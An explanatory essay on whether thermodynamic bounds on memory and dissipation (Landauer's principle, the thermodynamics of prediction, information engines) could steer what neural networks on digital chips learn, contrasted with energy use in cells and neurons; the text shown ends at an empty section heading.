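# Thermodynamic limits and learned models: why digital hardware separates energy from function

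## The argument and the physics it relies on

The thermodynamics of computation is the branch of physics that studies how much energy a system must use to store, change and erase information. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) proved that a system must waste some energy if it remembers things about its surroundings that do not help it predict what comes next. The paper concluded that a system with memory can reach the highest energetic efficiency only if it is predictive. It added that efficiency gives organisms a competitive advantage, which would be one reason for evolution to favour good predictors. *Learning with artificial and natural neural networks* (Cocco and Monasson, 2025) suggests, more loosely, that the brain's energy demand may have shaped how it computes. The brain has about 2% of the body's mass but uses as much as 20% of its energy, which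 may have led it, for example, to process only the differences between incoming signals and an internal model's predictions.

Does the energy required for memory push artificial neural networks towards modelling the world, as it does organisms? *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) uses the result of Still and colleagues to support a definition of intelligence that covers both artificial agents and living things. The paper proposes a way to measure intelligence and does not claim that physics steers training, though that claim would be a short step further. A simple argument against taking that step for networks on ordinary digital chips is that, even though the physics is correct, the energy spent does not affect what the network computes.

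### Networks, information and heat

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets its weights, the stored numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and the weights usually don't change afterward. They determine the function the network has learned, so the same input gives the same output, apart from deliberate randomness and small differences in rounding. The network models the world, in the modest sense needed here, if that function relies on regularities in whatever produced the data, as a good temperature forecast relies on the season.

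Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the values X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A record of fair coin tosses that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits about each toss, and a record of a different coin's tosses carries none. Still and colleagues measure a system's memory as the mutual information between its state and the signal acting on it.

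In physics, work is energy transferred in an orderly form, as when someone winds a spring. Heat is energy transferred to the random motion of molecules. A wound spring gives back most of the work, but friction turns the rest into heat that can't be recovered as work, a loss called dissipation. At the scale of molecules, the natural unit of energy is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, which is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room.

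### Erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer linked bits to heat in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* by asking what it takes to erase a bit. A particle in a landscape with two valleys can represent a bit, with the left valley standing for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle on the right wherever it began. Someone who knows where the particle is can do this without using any net energy, by pushing it over the hill if necessary and recovering the energy on the way down. But a computer applies the same operation whatever the data, without first checking where the particle is.

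Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to the same final state from both starting points, because the laws of mechanics are reversible and the reversed motion would have to lead from one state to two. Some energy must therefore be dissipated, and counting states gives the minimum. When two possible states become one, the particle's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least kT ln 2 of heat must go into the surroundings. This minimum is the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K.

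The limit applies to logically irreversible operations, whose inputs cannot always be determined from their outputs, such as erasing a bit or taking the AND of two bits. It also depends on how unpredictable the bits are. Landauer pointed out that resetting a row of bits to 1 takes no energy if they are all 1 already, and that resetting partly predictable bits can take less than the full amount, but only if someone knows the pattern and tailors the reset to it. The idea that prediction saves energy begins with this observation. Ordinary computers don't achieve this saving because their circuits reset every bit in the same way.

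Philosophers and physicists have repeatedly disputed Landauer's principle, and nobody tested it directly for fifty years. In *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) made the two valleys with a laser beam that switched rapidly between two points. They held a silica bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide in the beam, lowered the barrier between the points, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. The average heat released, measured over more than 600 cycles, fell towards the limit as the cycles grew longer. Random thermal motion can take the heat from a single run below the limit, but never the average.

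### Logical state and screening off

A chip's logical state is the pattern of zeros and ones it is taken to hold. Its physical state includes every exact voltage and charge, so a vast number of physical states correspond to one logical state. Landauer saw that dissipation helps maintain this correspondence. In one design he discussed, each signal was the combined vote of three earlier signals, and three agreeing votes gave a stronger push than two. Without dissipation, that difference in strength would survive into the next step and could build up over many steps. Dissipation removes the difference and leaves a standard 1. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) describes the result in modern machines as information "architecturally abstracted from matter" and contrasts it with nervous tissue, where signalling alters the structure that carries the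 signal.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach said that C screens off A from E when, once C is known, A makes no further difference to the probability of E: P(E | A and C) = P(E | C). In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but it adds no information for someone who already knows the air pressure, because the pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

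The argument claims that in digital chips, the logical state screens off physical energetics from a model's outputs. Anyone who knows the logical state and the program can work out the output, and measuring the chip's power use would add no information about it. Energy use may still correlate with the outputs. If some data make a chip run hotter, the heat is evidence about the data and therefore about the output. The voltages do cause the output, but only through the zeros and ones they represent.

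### The five steps

The argument can now go into five lines, four premises and a conclusion.

1. The thermodynamic bounds set a minimum price on physical memory.
2. Digital chips spend far more energy than the bounds require.
3. The logical results of these chips do not vary with the energy they spend.
4. Training and selection act on logical results.
5. So the bounds constrain how engineers can build chips, but they do not affect which function a network learns.

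The first premise rests on proofs and on experiments with very small systems such as the bead. Some of the proofs concern learning. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) shows that when a network learns a rule from a teacher's examples, the thermodynamic cost of learning limits how much information it can acquire. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) derives a limit of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat at room temperature for a learner that reuses its memory. The paper also shows that a learner supplied with blank memory can copy information onto it with as little heat as one likes, because copying onto a blank is reversible, though blanking the memory beforehand still has a thermodynamic cost.

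Measurement has to settle the second premise, and published ratios of actual energy use to the Landauer limit differ widely. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues put the energy of a silicon logic operation at about 1,000 times the limit, while Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, say that modern computers use a billion times more than the limit. The first figure probably covers a single switching event and the second something closer to a whole machine, but both gaps are large. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Erasing them all a million times at the Landauer limit would take about 0.05 joules, enough to lift an apple five centimetres. That leaves out the intermediate results of the arithmetic, which are far more numerous, but large training runs take megawatt-hours, and one megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion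 joules.

*Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) calls Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers" because the bound assumes that a designer may use any physical process. Real machines must finish quickly, follow a clock and work in separate modules, and each constraint adds unavoidable dissipation. The minimum for a practical computer is therefore above kT ln 2 per bit, but nobody yet knows by how much. This weakens the second premise a little if that premise means "far above any physical minimum". It does less harm to the argument as a whole, since a higher minimum would matter to learning only if it differed between learned functions and something in training responded to the difference.

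The evidence for the third premise comes from circuit engineering, and the premise can be tested directly by changing the power a chip draws, within its working range, and checking whether its answers change. Operators already do something similar. Cocco and Monasson mention that capping the power of graphics processors slows the training of a language model and may reduce its total energy use. Lowering the cap doesn't require any change to the arithmetic.

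The fourth premise rests on how people train networks and choose between them. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss is calculated from logical values and ordinarily contains no term for the energy the hardware uses. The forum post *Convergence Towards World-Models* attributes networks' world models entirely to loss reduction. To reduce its loss, a system has to pick out the correlations that affect it, and richer correlations require a richer model of what lies behind the data. If that is right, a network could acquire a world model without any contribution from thermodynamics.

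The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises. If engineers built a digital chip that ran at the physical limit, the second premise would be false, but the network would still learn the same function as long as the chip's results did not depend on its energy use and training used only those results. The fourth premise is easier to challenge than the third, because developers do care what a model costs to run.

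### Two pressures that share a name

Much disagreement comes from confusing two things that are both called energy pressure. Thermodynamic selection pressure is a tendency for some systems or functions to survive because they dissipate less at the level of the physical bounds. Energy-cost pressure is the preference of designers and operators for models that use less electricity or hardware, regardless of those bounds. Energy-cost pressure certainly exists. Wolpert and colleagues report that information technology used roughly 6 to 10% of the world's electricity in 2018, and that lowering energy use has become a central concern of computer engineering. A company that replaces a large model with a smaller one to save power has let energy influence which function it keeps, but it would have made the same choice if the Landauer limit were zero.

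The two pressures differ in why one function costs more than another. Under one, the reason is a law of physics about information, and under the other it is circuit design or the price of power. People may confuse the two because a meter reading does not distinguish them. Takahashi and Hayashi distinguish the energy a device consumes from the heat that appears in thermodynamic inequalities, but these amounts are nearly equal for a chip that stores little energy and does no mechanical work.

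Either pressure can shape what a network learns only if three conditions hold. Functions must differ in how much energy they use, that difference must affect which function is kept, and the effect must be large enough to matter despite the other influences on which function is kept. The first two conditions adapt those that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists as variation among individuals, associated differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance. A network has no offspring, so the second condition requires only that something in training or deployment keeps the function that uses less energy. The third condition is needed because a real advantage can be too small to overcome chance.

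Djordjevic's paper contains a toy example that can be used to test the conditions. Three agents face a task in which each observation has one useful bit and one irrelevant bit. The first agent stores the useful bit, the second stores both, and the third stores only the irrelevant one. At the Landauer limit, over eight rounds, the first dissipates 16 units of kT ln 2, the second 24 and the third 16. Dissipation therefore varies with the size of the memory, and the agent that has learned nothing useful dissipates exactly as much as the one that has learned the rule. The difference has no consequences for the agents, because the reward depends only on choosing the right action. It is also tiny, since eight units come to about 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A real chip might use a billion times that energy for the extra operations, which would become noticeable over a long enough computation. But that amount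 depends on the circuit's design, and eight extra operations on useful bits would use about the same energy.

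## Theory: why useless memory costs energy

Under Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same whether or not the bit was useful. A 2012 theorem by Still and colleagues distinguishes useful from useless information in a physical system that an outside signal drives at random. The proof is short, and the conclusions it supports depend heavily on its conditions.

### The derivation

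The system has a state s and receives a signal whose present value is x and next value is x′. Its energy E(s, x) depends on both the state and the signal, just as a compass needle's energy depends on its own direction and that of the magnetic field. Work steps alternate with relaxation steps. In a work step, the signal jumps from x to x′ while the state stays fixed, and the work the signal does is the resulting change in energy, E(s, x′) − E(s, x). In a relaxation step, the signal stays fixed while the state drifts towards equilibrium with the new signal, and the system exchanges heat with its surroundings.

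Some of the work could in principle be recovered. The recoverable part of a system's energy is its free energy, and for a system that has not settled into equilibrium the formula is

F = ⟨E⟩ − kT H(s|x).

The angle brackets mean an average, and the entropy is in nats (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats). Uncertainty lowers the free energy because extracting energy from a system requires some knowledge of its state.

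The dissipation in a work step is the average work minus the rise in free energy:

work = ⟨E(s, x′)⟩ − ⟨E(s, x)⟩

rise in F = ⟨E(s, x′)⟩ − ⟨E(s, x)⟩ − kT [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)]

The energies cancel, which leaves kT [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)]. Mutual information is I(s;x) = H(s) − H(s|x), and H(s) is the same before and after because the state has not moved. So

dissipation = kT [I(s;x) − I(s;x′)] = kT (I_mem − I_pred).

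I_mem is the system's memory of the present signal, and I_pred is its predictive information about the next signal value. The difference is the nonpredictive information, which Still and colleagues call "useless nostalgia". When the signal changes, its new value is usually a poorer guide to the system's state than the old value was, and the energy that could have been recovered with the better guide is lost. For a single work step, this lost energy exactly equals the nonpredictive information when both are expressed in the same units, however far the system is from equilibrium.

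Over a whole run of steps, relaxation wastes energy too. Free energy falls on average while the state settles, so the total dissipation is at least kT times the nonpredictive information summed over the run. Still and colleagues use this to tighten Landauer's principle. If the system's own entropy, given the signal, falls by ΔH during the run, then

heat released ≥ kT [ΔH + Σ (I_mem − I_pred)].

Landauer's principle supplies the first term. The second means that a device with useless information about whatever drives it cannot reach the Landauer limit.

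The theorem has several conditions. The system must start in equilibrium with a heat bath at one temperature and stay in contact with it. Its next state can depend only on its present state and the present signal (the system is Markovian), so any trace of older signals must be in the state itself. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors*, which re-derived the result in 2017, points out that the bound on heat also requires free energy to fall during relaxation. The system must not influence the signal, but the signal must do work on the system. This requires E to depend on x, since otherwise the signal could neither do work on the system nor leave a trace in it. The signal can follow any random process, and the system does not need to be designed around it.

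### A signal that flips one time in ten

Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. A system that copies it perfectly has one bit of memory. The next value matches the copy nine times in ten, so 0.531 bits of the memory are predictive. The other 0.469 bits are nonpredictive, and the system dissipates 0.469 × kT ln 2 because of them, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step at 300 K.

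A copy that is wrong one time in ten holds only 0.531 bits about the present signal. It matches the next value if it is right and the signal stays the same, or if it is wrong and the signal flips, so the probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. About 0.320 bits are therefore predictive and 0.211 bits are wasted, and copies with more errors waste even less.

| Chance that the copy is wrong | Memory (bits) | Predictive (bits) | Nonpredictive (bits) | Waste per work step at 300 K (joules) |
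|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 | 6.1 × 10⁻²² |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 1.2 × 10⁻²² |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out the loss during relaxation, which depends on how the system works. In a two-state system, for example, a mismatch with the signal might raise the system's energy by 2.2 kT. Once settled, the system is mismatched 10% of the time. Each change of signal raises the average chance of a mismatch from 10% to 18%, so the signal does 0.08 × 2.2 kT = 0.176 kT of work per step, all of which ends up as heat. The nonpredictive information accounts for 0.146 kT of this and relaxation for the remaining 0.03 kT.

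If the signal instead flips nine times in ten, the state is as informative about the next value as before, because anyone who knows the rule can bet on the opposite value. The nonpredictive part is therefore still 0.146 kT. But the total loss is now 1.58 kT, nine times what it was, because the system does not use the rule and its state usually doesn't match the next signal. Predictive information in the theorem's sense is a correlation between the state and the next signal, and a system can have a lot of it and still waste a lot of energy.

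The gap between the bound and the true loss therefore varies. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) compares the two in simple models. When the signal changes slowly enough for the system to stay near equilibrium, nonpredictive information accounts for all of the dissipation. Under faster driving it can account for a smaller share, but in these models that share has a minimum, which occurs when the driving is weak.

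### Laboratory evidence

No published experiment seems to have measured both sides of the equality. The closest evidence concerns the entropy term in the free energy, on which the derivation depends. In *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form*, Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer (2017) held a particle about a micrometre across in water and used rapid feedback to imitate a landscape with two valleys. They measured the work needed to erase a fraction of a bit and found that the Shannon entropy, the formula that defines H, set the lower bound on that work. *Experimental nonequilibrium memory erasure beyond Landauer's bound* describes a 2021 experiment that reset a memory that started out of equilibrium, which is when the extra free energy matters. The memory was a charged silica sphere, 74 nanometres in radius, levitating in a vacuum.

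Another experiment bears on the Markov condition. In *Extracting work from hidden degrees of freedom* (2026), the particle sat in a viscoelastic fluid, which recovers slowly from a disturbance and so retains traces of where the particle has been. The experimenters extracted work from those traces by measuring the particle's position twice, with a delay between measurements. In such surroundings, information that has left the system can still be used to extract work, and the 2012 accounting does not cover this case.

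A direct test looks feasible. It would need a bead in a trap that switches at random with known probabilities, and a record of the bead's position and the work done on it at each switch. *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025) reviews many devices that already measure and control small particles in much this way. The lack of a direct test is a modest reason to doubt the theorem, because the proof uses only standard assumptions. It is much less certain whether the theorem gives anything a reason to predict.

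### From a bound to a pressure

A system with no memory wastes nothing. In the table, the copy that is wrong half the time is pure noise, yet it satisfies the bound perfectly. Selecting these systems only for low nonpredictive waste would therefore favour the one that had learned nothing. Dividing the waste by the predictive information does not solve this, because the ratio still favours a less accurate memory. The perfect copy wastes 0.88 bits for each bit it predicts, compared with 0.66 for the copy that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.58 for the copy that is wrong 30% of the time.

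Still and colleagues limited their conclusion to systems with memory. They argued that biological functions require some correspondence with the environment, so systems that perform them already have memory, and their result calls for the most predictive power at a given level of memory. Garner (2021) faced the same problem in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*. A device needs no memory to leave its input unchanged, so Garner had to include forecasting ability in the definition for the bound to constrain anything.

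When a system must store something, the bound can be lower for memory that helps predict the signal. Suppose a signal has two parts, one that flips a tenth of the time and one that is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the system must keep one bit. Storing the steadier part wastes 0.469 bits a step, while storing the coin toss wastes a full bit, so storing the steadier part saves about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules a step. But the bound doesn't require the system to store anything. In a neural network, that requirement comes from the loss, which already rewards storing the steadier part because it is useful.

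The theorem is also difficult to apply to a network on a chip because its derivation assumes that the signal the system models also does work on the system. In a chip, the power supply does the work. If a network forecasts temperatures, the readings reach it as stored zeros and ones, and the weather exerts no force on the charges that represent them. A wrong forecast does not raise the chip's energy the way a sudden turn of the magnetic field raises a compass needle's. One could apply the theorem to a single transistor, with its input voltage as the signal, but it would then limit what the transistor retains about that voltage, not what the network has learned about the weather.

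The condition that the system must not influence its signal also excludes a lot. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, dropped it. In their model, an agent receives a symbol S on some physical carrier and sends the carrier back with a symbol A on it, and the environment's next symbol may depend on A. They count animals foraging and AI models in conversation among such loops. If M is the agent's memory, the most work it can extract per round, in units of kT ln 2, is on average

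H(A|M) − H(S|M).

An agent gains on the first term by sending out symbols that are random even relative to its own memory, because it extracts work by letting heat randomise the carrier. It gains on the second term by predicting what arrives. When the agent's actions don't affect the environment, it can do both at once, and the efficient agents are the predictive ones, in agreement with the earlier theory. When the environment responds to those actions, the two goals conflict, because remembering an action helps the agent predict the response but makes the action less random relative to its memory.

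Fiderer and colleagues give the example of an environment that answers 0 with 0 and answers 1 with a coin toss. The best agent there has no memory, picks 0 about 71% of the time and gains 0.27 kT ln 2 a round. If it recorded its own actions, it would predict the answers better, but by the same formula it would lose 0.29 kT ln 2 a round. Fiderer and colleagues conclude that predictive agents are generally inefficient in loops of this sort. So even close to the physical limits, saving energy can conflict with predicting well. In 2013, *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* reported a related tension in model receptors, which predicted best at response speeds where they also dissipated a lot of energy.

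### Finite models and the size of memory

Low dissipation does not always go with a small memory either. *Thermodynamics of complexity and pattern manipulation* (Garner, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) studies devices that write a pattern onto a tape and devices that extract work from one. The writing devices with the least memory dissipated the least, which looked like a physical version of Occam's razor. For the extracting devices, extra memory made no difference as long as the device could anticipate the pattern.

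The 2017 result assumed that a device's memory contains no information about future output beyond what the past output gives. Garner relaxed this assumption in the 2021 paper, and the razor no longer held. A device that writes the signal with the 10% flips needs to remember only the last symbol. When it draws a new symbol, it has to erase its record of the old one, which is already on the tape, and that wastes at least 0.469 kT ln 2. If it works one symbol ahead, it draws the next symbol while it still holds the last, then moves the last one onto the tape instead of erasing it, which reduces the minimum waste to zero. More complicated patterns need a longer buffer, and for some of them the waste only approaches zero as the buffer grows.

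In general, the energy a device wastes is determined by the information about the past that it discards and that never shows up in its later behaviour. For a device that only follows a signal one step at a time, Garner arrives at the same formula as Still and colleagues. This supports the 2012 result by a separate route, but also weakens any claim that thermodynamics favours simple models as such.

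### Data as fuel

A more promising route from energy to learning starts with systems that use patterns in their input to obtain work. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones to obtain work from heat. Modern versions, called information engines, also obtain work from heat, but without breaking any physical laws, because they use up order in a sequence of physical symbols. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2022), in *Thermodynamic machine learning through maximum work production*, asked which engine gets the most work out of a given sequence.

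The simplest case is a particle that is either up or down, with no energy difference between the two. An engine designed for a particle that is up with probability p first raises the energy of the up state by −kT ln p and that of the down state by −kT ln (1 − p), so raising the likelier state takes less work. The engine then slowly makes the two energies equal while the particle spreads over both states. Finally, it drops both levels to zero, which gives back kT ln 2 whichever state the particle is in. If p is 0.8, the engine gains 0.47 kT from a particle that starts up and loses 0.92 kT on one that starts down. The average gain is 0.19 kT if the particle is up 80% of the time. An engine designed for the wrong probability gains less on average than one designed for the right one.

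For a sequence of L symbols, each with n possible values, the most efficient engines extract on average

W = kT [ln P + L ln n],

where P is the probability that the engine's model gives to the sequence it met. Only P depends on the model, so the engine that extracts the most work is also the one with the most likely model. Choosing the model that makes the data most likely is a standard method in statistics, and developers train language models in essentially this way.

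Prediction does beat having no memory here. On the signal that flips one time in ten, an engine that remembers the last symbol and has the right probabilities gains 0.531 kT ln 2 per step, about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An engine without memory gains nothing, because each symbol on its own is equally likely to take either value.

The gain comes from the data, because the engine extracts work from the physical carriers of the symbols and leaves them random. A chip that trains a language model has the same mathematical objective, but for unrelated reasons. It draws its power from the mains and leaves the text as orderly as before.

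Something must also choose the best engine. In the procedure Boyd and colleagues describe, someone has to give copies of the data to many candidate engines and keep the one that produces the most work. They suggest that nature might tend to do the same, but say that such a law "has yet to be revealed".

*Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite-State Information Engines* (2026) removes the need to know the source's probabilities in advance. It shows that every general-purpose compression method yields an engine that works on any sequence, and that engines also define compression codes. If LZ78 compression cannot shorten a sequence, no engine with a finite number of states can use it as fuel. The link between finding patterns and extracting work is therefore very general, but it still applies only to systems that use their data as fuel.

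### Thermodynamic overfitting

When an engine has more memory than the data justify, the work it extracts from past data is a poor guide to the work it will extract from future data. With unlimited memory, the engine that extracts the most work from the training data is one that has stored the training sequence. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues studied this problem in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024), using engines with one, two or three memory states. They generated 100 symbols from a random process with five hidden states, trained engines on the first symbol, the first two and so on, and calculated how much work each would extract from new symbols.

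During training, more memory either helped or made no difference. When trained on fewer than about 20 symbols, the engines often reached kT ln 2 per symbol, the maximum for any engine, because they had found a rule that reproduced the sequence exactly. On fresh data, the three-state engine's predicted loss was infinite until it had trained on about 50 symbols. This is because the engine assigns probability zero to any symbol that never appeared in a given memory state during training, and the formula for W includes the logarithm of that probability, which is minus infinity. By 100 symbols, the same engine was close to the best possible performance.

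The paper's remedy is to penalize complexity during training. An engine with more extreme probabilities takes more energy to set up, and subtracting that energy from the work has the same effect as adding a constant to every count, so no probability is ever zero. A second penalty accounts for the energy the engine loses while its memory synchronizes with the input. With these penalties, the engines did well on fresh data. Boyd and colleagues take this as a sign that physical constraints help produce predictive intelligence. The evidence is weaker than that, because they proposed the form of the set-up energy themselves and left its size as an adjustable parameter. It would be more convincing if the physics fixed both.

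A stored correlation may also have no value. Sudo (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Learning*, defines the value of a memory as the extra work it makes available on future tasks, compared with the best strategy that cannot read it. For any number n, Sudo constructs a device whose memory gains n bits of correlation with both its training record and the world but has zero value throughout. Some of Sudo's devices learn efficiently but lose the value of what they learned when the tasks change, while others learn inefficiently and keep it. Sudo claims this only for specially constructed devices, but these counterexamples are enough to rule out a general law linking efficient learning to later performance. Djordjevic similarly argues that the 2012 theorem and related results explain why thermodynamics matters to learning but do not specify which learned distinctions are relevant.

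### Dissipative adaptation

All of these arguments treat dissipation as something to avoid. The physicist Jeremy England and colleagues have argued that matter under a steady external drive may tend towards structures that dissipate more, an idea called dissipative adaptation. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (Ueltzhöffer, 2020) gives the formula behind it. If a system starts in state I, the odds of it ending in state II rather than state III are the product of three factors. The first depends on the energies of II and III, and the second on how easily the system can get to and from each. The third is A(III)/A(II), where A is the average of e^(−W/kT) over the ways of reaching a state and W is the work dissipated on the way.

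Because the average is over an exponential, reliable dissipation matters more than a high mean. If every route to II dissipates 2 kT, then A(II) is 0.14. If half the routes to III dissipate 4 kT and the rest dissipate nothing, the mean is the same but A(III) is 0.51. Other things being equal, II is therefore nearly four times as likely as III.

This seems to contradict the idea that physics favours efficient predictors. Ueltzhöffer tries to reconcile the two with a hierarchy. Sunlight drives simple chemistry, whose products can feed more complex structures, and so on, with less energy available at each level. Near the top, a structure can harvest only slightly more work than it needs to maintain itself, so only efficient structures survive. The second law still favours such a structure over none, because it dissipates energy that would otherwise stay stored.

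The argument is attractive but has weak points. The dissipation factor decides the outcome only when the end states have similar energies and are about equally easy to reach, and nothing guarantees that a predictor and its rivals meet these conditions. Ueltzhöffer lists the conditions a simulation should include but does not present one. The trend may also be the opposite in some systems. Boyd and colleagues mention research suggesting that driven systems come to absorb less work from what drives them.

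Scarcity alone would not produce prediction either, since a structure with little energy to spare might do better by giving up its memory. One condition on the list is therefore essential: the energy source must vary over time in a way that makes it easier to tap for a system that can predict the variation. An organism that depends on the tides or the seasons may well meet this condition. Engineers make a chip's power supply as steady as they can, and a better model of the training data does not bring the chip more current.

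## Living cells and neurons: whether energy costs select for prediction

A cell that wastes energy has less left for growth, and its descendants inherit the wasteful machinery. The energy a biological function uses can therefore affect whether that function survives, so any thermodynamic pressure towards prediction should be easier to find in organisms than in artificial neural networks. Organisms certainly economise on energy, but it is harder to show that they do so by using less of it on useless memory.

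### Machines that work close to the limits

Cells power most of their work by splitting a small molecule called ATP. Each molecule yields about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 19 kT, so a molecular machine that wastes a few kT per step loses a noticeable share of its energy. The enzyme ATP synthase makes ATP with two rotary motors on a common shaft. The first motor, Fo, turns irregularly and drives the second, F1, which assembles the ATP. Biophysicists have run single F1 motors in reverse, splitting ATP to turn a load, and found that the motors convert nearly all of the energy into work when they turn slowly.

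The 2012 theorem fits ATP synthase better than most of biology, because here the signal (the turning shaft) does work on the system that tracks it. Quenneville and Sivak describe F1 as containing an implicit prediction of Fo's rotation, which should include little useless information if the enzyme is to make ATP with as little energy as possible. Their calculations use simpler two-state models. In these models, if the system relaxes at rate k and its environment switches at rate κ, nonpredictive information accounts for at least 1/(1 + κ/k) of the dissipation. For a system that relaxes nine times as fast as its environment switches, that is at least 90%.

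In a machine like this, selecting for efficiency would also select against useless memory. But F1 only has to follow a shaft, so it has very little to predict, and its high efficiency could equally reflect selection for a good mechanical fit between the two motors.

Protein synthesis is also fairly efficient. A ribosome builds a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Picking the right one of 20 lowers the entropy by k ln 20, so the minimum energy is kT ln 20, or about 3 kT. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) calculated that the four ATP a ribosome uses per amino acid is about 26 times this minimum. Copying DNA takes 12 ATP per letter, 165 times the minimum. These ratios depend on what is counted. If every DNA building block counts as distinguishable from every other, the minimum for copying rises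 tenfold and the ratio falls to about 16. Whole cells can also be much less efficient than their ribosomes. The smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because so much of their protein synthesis replaces damaged proteins.

Kempes and colleagues say their figures are consistent with strong selection for efficiency but do not prove it, since most chemical processes that could do the same job might be about as efficient. Even if selection did produce this efficiency, that would not be evidence of selection for prediction, because a ribosome translates a stored sequence, and the minimum it approaches is the energy needed to put amino acids in order.

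### Neurons pay far more

Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, estimates that sending one bit through a chemical synapse, the junction between two neurons, takes about 100,000 kT of energy. A synapse uses about 5 million kT to acquire one bit during learning. The Landauer limit is 0.69 kT.

The most detailed measurements come from flies' eyes. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded the voltage inside light-sensitive cells of four species while a light flickered at random. They calculated how many bits per second each cell's voltage carried about the flicker, and used the cell's voltage and electrical resistance to estimate how much ATP it spent pumping ions back across its membrane. In bright light, a blowfly photoreceptor carried about 1,000 bits per second and used about 7 billion ATP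 per second, or 7 million per bit. A fruit fly photoreceptor carried about 200 bits per second on roughly a twenty-fifth of the energy, so it used about a fifth as much energy per bit.

The cells use some of this energy just to stay ready to respond. In complete darkness they still used about a fifth of what they used in daylight, which in a blowfly came to about 2% of the fly's resting metabolism. Faster cells used more energy in the dark as well. Niven and colleagues argue that this energy use creates selection pressure to remove excess capacity. In male blowflies, for example, photoreceptors that face forward carry more information than those that face sideways or backwards, which have poorer optics.

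This is good evidence that the need to save energy shapes neurons, but it shows only a pressure against carrying more bits than the animal needs. The measurements counted every bit about the flicker equally, whether or not it could have helped the fly predict anything.

Much of the energy cells use for signaling goes to overcoming distance and noise. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy in principle, but a signal in a cell has to stand out from thermal fluctuations. Bryant and Machta (2022), in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, calculated that when molecules carry the signal by diffusing over a distance r from a sender of size a to a receiver of size b, the minimum energy is about 0.9 r²/ab, in kT per bit. With a sender and receiver of about 10 nanometres, the minimum is around 10,000 kT per bit over one micrometre, roughly the distance from a bacterium's receptors to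 its motors. It rises exponentially if the signal changes too fast for the molecules to cross the gap in time.

| Process | Energy used (kT) | Multiple of the Landauer minimum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one amino acid to a protein | 77 | 26 | Kempes and colleagues |
| Copying one letter of DNA | 230 | 165 | Kempes and colleagues |
| Sending one bit 1 micrometre by diffusion (calculated minimum) | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | Bryant and Machta |
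| Sending one bit through a synapse | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | Karbowski |
| Storing one bit in a synapse by learning | 5 × 10⁶ | 7 × 10⁶ | Karbowski |
| Sending one bit in a blowfly photoreceptor | 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ | Niven and colleagues |

One estimate differs sharply from these. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the Landauer limit for the whole human brain at 2.37 watts and the power the brain uses for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times as much. The paper treats each new stretch of a neuron's waveform as erasing the previous one, and calls the result a rough reference. A limit of 2.37 watts would require the brain to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or roughly ten billion per neuron. A blowfly photoreceptor carries about a thousand bits per second, so the high efficiency probably comes from the way the paper counts bits.

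### The cost of prediction in a model sensor

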